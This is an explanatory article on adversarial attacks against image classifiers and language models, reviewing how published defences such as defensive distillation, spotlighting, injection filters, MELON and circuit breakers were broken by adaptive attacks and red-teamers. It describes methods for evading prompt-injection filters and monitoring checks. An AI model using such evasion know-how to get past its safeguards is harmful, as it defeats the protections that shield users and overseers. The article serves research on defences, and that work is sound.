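# Adversarial attacks and defences: can safety added after training keep pace?

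## What are adversarial attacks, and what counts as repairing a model after training?

An adversarial attack is an input to a machine-learning model, or a change to the model itself, designed to make the model fail. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how altered images have led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs and have sent self-driving cars towards oncoming lanes. For language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, failure usually means giving help the developer meant the model to withhold, or following a stranger's instructions instead of the user's.

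Attacks on image classifiers had clear rules. The attacker wanted a wrong label and could change each pixel only slightly, often by at most 8/255 (about 3%) of its range, and anyone could count the errors on a test set. "Harmful" help has no comparable definition, and a chatbot attacker can type anything. Rando, Zhang and colleagues conclude in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the move to language models has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and measure, while even the simple image version remains largely unsolved.

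### Two stages of training

Developers make a language model in two main stages. The first and longest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. Whenever a prediction is wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units affect one another. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text but has not been trained to act as an assistant.

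The model learns to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests during post-training, which needs far less computing power than the initial training but much more human labour. Developers first train the base model further on examples of good answers. They then have people rate its answers, and reward the model for giving the kind the raters prefer. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

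By that point the model can already produce harmful content. Nobody intended this, but a model that learns to predict text learns whatever the text contains, and the same virology papers that help it answer a student's question may also help it assist with dangerous biology. Vassilev and colleagues describe post-training as a way to curb unwanted tendencies left by pretraining, and they warn that attackers may later try to "recover or re-enable" the harmful capabilities. This wording implies that the capabilities survive refusal training. Much of the argument about adding safety after training depends on how far that is true.

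### What the attacker can touch

The most useful way to group attacks on language models is by what the attacker controls. An attacker who controls only the prompt, the text a user sends to the model, can attempt a jailbreak, which is an input that gets the model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Known techniques include role-play, translation into less common languages and automated searches for strings of characters that make a compliant answer more likely. Many jailbreaks work on some requests but not others. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which makes it much more useful to an attacker.

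In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of the tests researchers use for attacks on language models, distinguishes injections, which arrive through an external source, from jailbreaks, which come directly from the user. Injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its data as a single run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases. The victim is often the user, whose email assistant might forward private messages to the attacker. The exposure grows as companies deploy agents, which are models that act through tools with little supervision. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), from the security firm Gray Swan, several AI companies and the British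 and American government institutes for AI testing, list emails, documents and code repositories as places where such instructions can be hidden.

Some authors use these terms more loosely and apply "prompt injection" to attacks by the user as well, so a published injection rate may include attacks that others would call jailbreaks.

Tampering goes further by changing the model's weights or internal activations to remove its safeguards, for example by training it a little more. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, though some developers also sell customers the means to fine-tune a model that stays on the company's own computers. Rando and colleagues point out that tampering would have been pointless in the older field, since anyone who can retrain an image classifier can trivially make it inaccurate. Someone who tampers with a language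 model wants to use a particular ability, and may not care if the retraining damages its other skills.

A further route, planting text in the training data, strikes before the model exists.

How much an attacker knows is separate from what the attacker controls. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its weights, and can calculate which change to an input would push the model furthest towards the wanted answer, without altering the model. A black-box attacker can only send queries and read the replies, like most users of a commercial chatbot. Intermediate cases are common; an attacker might know a model's design but not its weights. White-box methods can also help against closed models, because an input developed on an open-weight model sometimes works on a closed one.

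The attacker may also know the defence and tailor an attack to it, which is called an adaptive attack. Researchers prefer to test defences with adaptive attacks because a defence that stops only attackers who are unaware of it offers little assurance.

### How often an attack succeeds

Most tests of machine learning measure average performance on typical inputs, but security depends on the worst input that a determined opponent will eventually find. A system can therefore do very well on these tests and still be insecure. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The attackers trained an opponent using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat a superhuman version of the program 97% of the time. FAR.AI acknowledged that Go might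 not be typical of other settings, but chose it because a program built to beat opponents should be unusually hard to exploit.

Researchers usually measure attacks by their attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, on which an attack works. The two shares can be very different. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version that counts an attack as successful on a request if any one of the model's answers is judged harmful, so the rate depends on the number of tries.

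Suppose that each try succeeds 1% of the time and that the tries are independent. The chance that 300 tries all fail is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. A developer who tested once would miss the weakness 99% of the time, even though an attacker could nearly always exploit it by using a simple script to repeat the attack. In general, K independent tries with success probability p succeed at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K.

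Real attacks depart from this formula, largely because some requests are harder than others. Suppose that out of 100 harmful requests, ten work on 10% of tries and ninety never work. The average success rate on a single try is again 1%, but after 300 tries it has risen only to 10%. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder form of this effect in data on 159 harmful requests that other researchers had put repeatedly to leading models. The success rate for any single request approached 100% about as fast as the formula predicts. The average over all the requests rose much more slowly, because a small fraction had such tiny chances of success that they needed very many tries. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Every request worked on it within the permitted number of tries, so there were no extremely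 hard requests to slow the average's rise.

Results for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that newer ones have since replaced, show the size of the gap. The reported figures come from *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, The Decoder's news article on a test by Gray Swan. The right-hand column gives the formula's result for the single-try rate.

| Tries | Reported success of strong prompt injections | Success if tries were independent and equally likely to work |
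|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

Repeated attempts still help an attacker, though less than the simple calculation implies. Earlier attempts can also change the odds of later ones, in either side's favour. Attackers learn from their failures and improve later attempts, while a company that notices a run of suspicious requests can close the account.

An attack's chance of success depends on the setting as well as the number of attempts. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's documentation, reported that prompt injections against the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, failed on all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model was operating a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the chance that at least one had succeeded was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with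 them.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on how harmful answers are identified. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models. Translating requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when a second language model had to judge the answer specific and convincing. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers only translated the request back into English.

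The same team put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 100 times each, with no jailbreak and at the software's default level of randomness. The stricter judge had found no harmful answers in the ordinary baseline test, but it now found at least one for half of the requests. The true share may be lower, because some of the answers were incoherent or beside the point, and the judge had 100 chances per request to mislabel an answer as harmful. Even so, one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing when the same request is repeated.

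### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer can intervene at three points, the earliest of which is pretraining. Pretraining data filtering removes chosen material from the text so that the model never learns it, while safety pretraining adds or rewrites text so that the model learns safe behaviour from it. Both are forms of built-in safety, in which developers seek safety by choosing or changing what the model learns during pretraining. However, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *Second Key Update* that developers can hardly be sure of catching every harmful passage in such large datasets, and that some knowledge has both good and bad uses. For example, the coding skill that customers pay for is also useful for breaking into computers.

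The next place to add defences is post-training. Developers reward refusals and also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and then train it to resist the attacks that worked. They can also try "unlearning", which is further training meant to suppress dangerous knowledge the model already has.

Last, a developer can leave the model unchanged and add a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The classifier needs extra computing power, and it protects only a system that the developer runs, because someone who has downloaded the weights of an open model can leave it out.

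Post-hoc repair is any safeguard that developers add after pretraining, including post-training and filters. It also includes unlearning, which has the same target as data filtering but starts from a model that has already learned the material. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead groups data curation with refusal training, as safeguards inside the model's parameters, and treats filters separately. That grouping helps when asking who can switch a safeguard off, but dividing safeguards by timing is better for asking whether safety added late is weaker.

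All of these measures can lead to over-refusal, which means refusing or blocking harmless requests. A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so a defence's success rate means little unless we also know how much the defence hinders ordinary users.

Most developers now combine several safeguards. If three safeguards each let through one attack in ten and fail independently, only one attack in a thousand passes all three. But independence is as doubtful here as it was for repeated tries. Vassilev and colleagues caution that a filter which is itself a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

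Researchers disagree about whether repairing a model after training can keep pace with attackers or whether lasting safety has to begin in pretraining. Pessimists point out that refusal training leaves the dangerous ability in the weights, where someone can recover it, and that many defences have been broken. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* reported no known case of a machine-learning system for a non-trivial problem withstanding a well-resourced attack. Rando and colleagues set out an optimistic alternative to their own view, in which a complex defence may be secure enough if it makes successful attacks improbable, and blocking one kind of behaviour in every context may be easier than classifying every image correctly.

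## How did attacks and defences alternate in image recognition?

The history starts with two papers from 2013. One came from computer security, where spammers and the designers of spam filters were already in an arms race. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) was presented at a conference in 2013 and put online four years later. Biggio and colleagues attacked classifiers that counted keywords to sort PDF files into harmless and malicious. They calculated the gradient, the direction of change in the input that alters the classifier's score fastest, and changed each file step by step in that direction. They could only add keywords, because removing them would corrupt the file. Five to ten additions got almost any malicious file past a linear classifier, which adds up weighted counts. The attack worked almost as well when the attacker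 could not see inside the classifier and had to train a substitute on 100 files.

Neural networks at first seemed much safer. Their scores were nearly flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the attack's search stalled. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack that pulled each file towards typical harmless ones, and it succeeded far more often. The networks had looked secure because the first attack was poor, and many later defences would also look better than they were because they were tested against weak attacks.

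Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a similar weakness in deep networks that recognised photographs. For every image they tried, they could calculate a barely visible change that made the network misclassify it. In one set of examples, the network labelled altered pictures of quite different things all as "ostrich". Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while calculated changes about a sixteenth as large left none.

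Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. As a first countermeasure, Szegedy and colleagues kept mixing fresh altered images into the training data. This improved a small network's accuracy on ordinary digits, but their method of calculating the changes was too slow for wide use.

### Why tiny changes add up

Researchers initially attributed adversarial examples to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, which might leave scattered regions of error between the training images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued instead that the networks were too linear.

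A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker can change each of n inputs by at most ε. Raising the inputs with positive weights by ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε increases the score by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. With 10,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per input, the score rises by 0.01 × 0.1 × 10,000 = 10, although each input contributes only 0.001 on average.

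Random noise is a poor test of security because random changes mostly cancel out. If 10,000 inputs each move up or down by 0.01 at random and every weight has size 0.1, the output typically shifts by 0.01 × 0.1 × √10,000, or 0.1, which is a hundredth of the shift an attacker can cause.

Deep networks are nonlinear, but designers build them from components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore proposed a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the network's error. It fooled one digit classifier on 89.4% of images. The attack needed so little computation that they could also train the network on the altered images, which reduced its error rate under the same attack to 17.9%. The retrained network's average confidence on the images it still got wrong was 81.4%.

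The linear explanation is incomplete. Its central assumption is that an image and its altered version lie in a region where the network behaves linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found that it usually failed. The slope of the network's output also changed more often along the attack's direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above is exact for linear classifiers but only a useful approximation for deep networks.

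### Defensive distillation and its defeat

Flattening a network's gradients might stop attackers who follow them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) tried this in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, with a method called defensive distillation. A classifier's last layer divides raw scores by a constant T, the "temperature", and turns the results into probabilities. A higher T makes the probabilities less extreme. They trained a network at high temperature and recorded the probabilities it gave for each training image. They then trained a second network with the same architecture, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities, and set T back to 1 for use.

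Distillation cut the success rate of an existing attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes that became the field's standard test. Its designers thought it worked because it could shrink the gradients by a factor of 10^30.

Defensive distillation lasted less than a year. In July 2016, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed that a slightly modified standard attack succeeded on 96.4% of digit images. That same month, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the method still stopped two older attacks. The results are compatible because only Carlini and Wagner had adapted their attack to the defence.

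Carlini and Wagner's longer follow-up, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), reported attacks that succeeded 100% of the time on both datasets and explained why older attacks had failed. Training at T = 100 had made the network's raw scores roughly 100 times larger. At T = 1, the probabilities were then so close to 0 and 1 that ordinary computer arithmetic rounded the gradient to exactly zero. Older attacks therefore had no direction to follow, although misclassified images were still close by. For digits, the average change an attacker needed rose only from 1.76 to 2.2 in Euclidean distance. The new attacks avoided the rounding problem by working from the raw scores. The fast gradient sign method still failed after a correction for the rounding, and Carlini and Wagner could not say why.

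### Three reviews of published defences

Other researchers tried to detect altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten. Many missed altered images even when the attacker did not know a detector was present. The designers had measured differences produced by the particular attacks they tried, and had mistaken these for intrinsic differences between altered and natural images.

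In the next review, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to resist attackers with full knowledge of the model, but none had a mathematical proof. The review found that seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner beat six of those seven completely and the other partially.

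They called this effect "obfuscated gradients" and described three causes. Some defences included steps such as rounding, which have no usable gradient. Others made random choices, so a gradient calculated for one draw was wrong for the next. The third group passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. None of these defences removed the misclassified images. An attacker could still find them by replacing the rounding step with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, averaging over many random draws, or reformulating the problem to avoid the long chain.

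The designers had trusted their defences because strong gradient-based attacks had failed against them. One team had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and cut accuracy to zero. Another team had tested its randomised network only against an attack that took a single gradient step.

There had been warning signs. One defence encoded pixel values in coarse steps, and its designers reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge of it. Images made to fool a different network, which take less knowledge of the defence to produce, lowered accuracy to 67%. An attacker who knows more should never do worse, so the full-knowledge attack was not working properly.

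By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and brought the accuracy of every one substantially below its claimed level. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to change it for their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that could rise without moving the model closer to a wrong answer.

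One defence looked so well tested that the reviewers initially expected it to withstand their attacks. It combined a separate detector for each class, and its designers had tried an attack that raised the scores of the detectors for all the wrong classes. The reviewers instead targeted one wrong class at a time, which lowered accuracy from 55% to 37%.

The table gives examples from the two later reviews. All the attacks could change each colour value by about 8/255 of its range. The first column of figures gives accuracy under the designers' own attack, or a close reproduction of it.

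| Defence | Accuracy under the earlier attack | Accuracy under a tailored attack | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse pixel encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Cleaning images with a generative model | 46% | 9% | Athalye and colleagues |
| Discontinuous network units with adversarial training | 50% | 0.16% | Tramèr and colleagues |
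| A separate detector for each class | 55% | 37% | Tramèr and colleagues |

Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences that illustrated different ideas, so the failure of all thirteen does not give a failure rate for the whole field. They also drew a more general conclusion, that nobody can fully automate adaptive testing. They needed no new techniques, but no single attack would have beaten all thirteen defences.

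Standard tests still help to expose weak defences. The best known is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, AutoAttack's creators re-examined more than 50 defended models and found that the reported accuracy of most was over ten percentage points too high. An AutoAttack score can also be too high, because an attack tailored to the model may fool it more often.

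### Training against the worst case

Two of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined did not rely on hidden gradients, and the reviewers could not push either below its claimed accuracy. Both were forms of adversarial training. The stronger came from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who began by defining what a robust classifier should achieve:

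min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label and θ the network's weights. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is, and δ is the attacker's change to the image, whose size ‖δ‖ may not exceed ε. The inner part finds the most damaging permitted change to each image. E averages the resulting losses over the images. The outer part minimises this average by adjusting the weights. If the loss is small even for the worst δ, no permitted attack can succeed on that image, whatever search method the attacker uses.

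Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training relies on an approximation called projected gradient descent. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used typical settings for CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255. One training step runs as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and add a small random change to each, within the limit.
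2. Calculate how the loss would respond to a change in each colour value, and move every value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Reset any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original to that limit.
4. Repeat the second and third operations until the attack has made ten moves.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its loss on the altered images, which keep their correct labels.

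The next batch uses a new attack, calculated against the updated network. If the altered images stayed the same throughout training, the network could learn to recognise them without becoming robust in general.

The approximation might have missed much worse changes. To check, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The searches ended at different points but with very similar losses. They conjectured that a network able to resist this attack would resist any other attack that relies on gradients. They had experimental evidence but no proof, and the conjecture has held up well. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, and Athalye and colleagues measured 47% a year later.

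The strength of the attack used in training greatly affects robustness. The coarse-encoding defence in the table also included adversarial training, but against a weaker attack, and it was less robust than adversarial training alone.

### A guarantee from random noise

A better attack may still defeat an adversarially trained model, whereas randomised smoothing rules out successful attacks within a calculable distance of an image. The version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer.

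Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability of the most common class and pB that of the runner-up. The answer cannot change as long as the attacker's change is smaller, in Euclidean distance, than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding point on the standard bell curve. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two points are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

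The guarantee works because the noisy copies of the original and altered images overlap heavily, which limits how much the probability of any class can differ between them. In the example, a change of size 0.64 could at worst lower the leading class from 90% to 50% and raise the runner-up from 10% to 50%, so any smaller change must leave the leader ahead. The argument doesn't depend on the network's inner workings, so it holds against attacks that nobody has invented yet.

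The guarantee covers only a small distance, however. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of about 1.7, well outside the guaranteed 0.64. More noise can extend the radius, but it also hides detail that the classifier needs. The system must also estimate pA and pB, whose exact values are unknown, by classifying many noisy copies of every image. This takes a lot of computation for each certified answer and leaves a small chance of error.

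*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalised the guarantee beyond pixel noise to other kinds of noise, and applied it to attackers who tamper with training labels.

### The price, and the limits of scale

Robust classifiers have usually been less accurate on ordinary images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reported a modest drop in ordinary accuracy alongside better resistance to attack, and described this trade-off as common in adversarial training. The mid-sized CIFAR-10 networks in its comparisons were still only around 50% accurate under attack.

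The best models lose less accuracy on ordinary images because their developers use far more data and computation in training. The 2023 leader scored 93.27% on ordinary images and 71.07% under attack, according to a copy of the field's leaderboard that Carlini reproduces in *Initial Query*. An undefended network in Athalye and colleagues' tests scored 95% on ordinary images. The 2023 leader had trained on 50 million additional synthetic images, while CIFAR-10 itself contains 60,000 images. Adversarial training also requires about nine times as much computation per training step, according to Bartoldson and colleagues.

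Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack in 2024 by training on 300 million synthetic images, and this is still about the best robust accuracy on that dataset. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much robustness reduces accuracy, counted 98 models on the leaderboard's main CIFAR-10 list, none published after 2024.

To find out whether more computing power would close the gap, the same team trained networks of different sizes on synthetic datasets that varied in size and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off near 90%. Matching human performance with existing methods would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The team's record-setting model had used a little over 10^21 operations, nearly a billion times fewer.

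A small study with human volunteers suggested why the curves stop at 90%. People also misclassified about 10% of the attacked images, because the original labels no longer described them well. An image labelled "horse", for example, might no longer look like one. Part of the apparent failure therefore comes from the test, which allows changes that alter what the picture shows. But this explains only about 10 of the 26 percentage points between the best model and a perfect score.

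### Does the record favour built-in robustness?

An image classifier usually has one main training run, so nothing corresponds exactly to teaching a finished language model to refuse. The closest comparison is between defences that change how the network learns and those that are added around a finished network. Detectors and image-cleaning filters did badly in the reviews, while adversarial training, which shapes every update to the weights, has survived. Smoothing also depends on training in practice, because a network not trained on noisy images classifies them poorly and gets only small guarantees.

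Even so, the stage at which a defence is added does not explain whether it works. Defensive distillation was a training method, and the discontinuous units in the table were part of the network's design, yet both failed. Randomised smoothing's guarantee comes from a vote held after training, and the proof applies to any underlying classifier. Adversarial training and smoothing both specify exactly what the attacker may do and deal with the worst case within those limits.

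That exactness also limits them. Athalye and colleagues noted that training against changes capped at a certain amount per pixel gives only limited protection against changes capped by a different measure of distance. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), which studies attacks on systems that handle both images and text, reports that adversarial training scales poorly with model size. It found no defence that was scalable, provable and robust in practice against the attacks such systems face.

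The approach is even harder to apply to language models, because the formula needs a set of permitted changes, and an attacker writing a jailbreak can replace every word of a harmful request and still ask for the same thing.

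## Have defences for language models followed the same pattern?

Defences for language models have largely followed the same pattern. Many well-known defences from 2022 to 2025 stopped nearly every attack on a fixed list but failed against attacks tailored to them. Some newer defences have held up better, mainly against prompt injection.

The first defences were short instructions. Around the release of GPT-3.5 in 2022, developers found that a sentence in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's, could sometimes stop a model from leaking information. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that attackers soon learned to override it with a sentence of their own. In 2023, researchers showed that automated searches could find strings of characters that, when added to harmful requests, made models comply. Designers of later defences often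 tested them with published attacks or with a general-purpose search that they had not adapted to the defence.

In work also presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, set out to show that such tests prove little. They attacked twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

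Every attack followed the same loop: propose an input, score the defended system's response, keep the best attempts and use them to write new ones. The team used four kinds of attacker:

- Gradient attacks calculate which changes to the text would make a harmful answer more likely, much as attacks on image classifiers do with pixels. They are unreliable because an attacker has to swap whole words or word fragments, whereas pixel values can shift slightly.
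- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding those that score well. The team also gave this model the method section of the paper describing the defence.
- Search attacks use a language model to rewrite the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries to the target.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

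### Instructions in the prompt

Two of the twelve defences try to keep the model focused on the user's request. Spotlighting puts markers around trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an agent reads messages and files that may contain injections. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the team's search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against each defence.

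The instructions did little to produce the low starting figure. With Spotlighting, one standard injection worked on 1% of tasks against MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections, but on 28% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without Spotlighting, the rates were 5% and 30%.

RPO, a defence against jailbreaks, uses an automated search to write protective text and tune it against known attacks. Jailbreaks found with reinforcement learning still worked 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that beat these three defences and those that beat undefended models.

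### Training on known attacks

R2D2, another defence against jailbreaks, adapts the adversarial training that held up in image recognition. During training, an automated search keeps finding strings that would make the current model comply, and the model learns to refuse despite them. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that such strings made an R2D2 model comply with 7.8% of harmful requests, compared with 88.7% for a similar model with ordinary refusal training. But when another language model rewrote the requests, the R2D2 model complied with 59.9%.

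R2D2 had learned to refuse one structure, a request followed by a string. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) attacked it with a different structure and succeeded 90% of the time, or 100% after adding a random search. Adversarial training for images also protects less well against attacks that differ from those used in training.

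StruQ and MetaSecAlign train a model on examples of injections to teach it to separate the user's instructions from the data it reads. MetaSecAlign's designers reported that only 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded, but the search attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded against it 96% of the time. Their reinforcement-learning attacker beat StruQ in every case they tried, and it usually got past this kind of training by imitating text from the developer.

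### Filters and hidden checks

Nasr and colleagues also tested four filters designed to detect injections. At least three were small language models trained on harmless text and known attacks. The attacker could see each filter's confidence score and use it to revise the injection. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

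PIGuard did better, but it also cut the agent's score on AgentDojo's ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%. Many successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of harmless text.

Other defences rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel first asks a separate model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. Attacks still evaded this check by redefining the assigned task without openly replacing it, so the model still repeated the key.

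MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's request and once with a neutral one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material it read must have caused the action, so MELON flags an injection. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3, even without any knowledge of the defence. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, the search found injections that took effect only in the run with the user's request, and success rose to 95%.

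### Changing the model's internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers use to choose the next word. Zou and colleagues hoped that a defence acting on activations would not need to anticipate every jailbreak, because the model has to pass through the internal states that produce a harmful answer no matter how an attacker phrases the request.

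Their method, circuit breaking, uses two copies of a model. One stays frozen, while the other gets a small set of trainable weights. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run both copies on examples of harmful answers. If the model already refuses harmful requests, leave the requests out so that they don't trigger a refusal.
2. Penalise the trainable copy if its activations point in a similar direction to the frozen copy's. The penalty is the cosine of the angle between them, which reaches zero when they are orthogonal, or at right angles.
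3. Run both copies on harmless conversations, and penalise the trainable copy for any distance between its activations and the frozen copy's.
4. Adjust the trainable weights to reduce the combined penalty.

If h stands for the frozen copy's activations and h′ for the trainable copy's, the combined penalty is

a · max(0, cos(h, h′)) on harmful text + b · ‖h − h′‖ on harmless text.

At the start of training, a is large and b is zero, and by the end they are equal. When the finished model starts a harmful answer, its altered activations should lead to a refusal or incoherent text.

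On Llama 3 8B, circuit breaking cut the average success rate from 38.1% to 3.8% across nine attacks and a test with no attack. The model's score on a standard test of conversation hardly changed. The next month, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) reported 100% success with an attack that alters the numerical encoding of the input instead of its words. Zou and colleagues had tried a weaker version of this attack and succeeded 9.6% of the time. Ordinary chatbot users cannot alter the encoding, but Nasr and colleagues later reached 100% with text alone.

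Latent adversarial training applies the worst-case training from image recognition to activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, paired each harmful request x with a refusal y and a harmful answer z, and trained the model's weights θ to achieve

min over θ of the sum of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), where δ minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), z) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

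Here f is the part of the model that turns the request into activations, g is the part that turns activations into an answer, and L is low when the harmful answer is likely. For each request, the method first finds the change δ to the activations, no larger than ε, that makes the harmful answer most likely. It then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses even with δ applied. Sheshadri and colleagues changed the activations at four layers at once and also trained on harmless conversations to keep the model useful.

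Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with similar training against changes to the input's encoding. On Llama 3 8B, the combination reduced the success rate of automatically found strings from 19.7% to 0.9%, and that of attacks that supply the opening words of the model's answer from 48.8% to 6.8%. On the older Llama 2, the training needed over 700 times fewer passes through the model than R2D2, and the resulting model was at least as robust against all but one of the attacks. However, they could still jailbreak their Llama 3 model by hand.

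Skilled people did much better than automated attacks against both methods. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) gave experienced red-teamers a plain chat window and up to 30 minutes for each of 240 harmful requests. The red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of requests against Cygnet, a model that combines circuit breaking with other internal controls. Zou and colleagues had reported a 0% success rate for every text attack on Cygnet. Against three open defences, including circuit breaking and latent adversarial training, the red-teamers' success rate was 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points higher than that of six automated attacks combined.

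The gap may be only partly due to human ingenuity, because the automated attacks were limited to one message, while about 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took several. Even so, the automated results were a poor guide to which defence was stronger. Cygnet had resisted automated attacks better than plain circuit breaking, but the red-teamers broke it more often.

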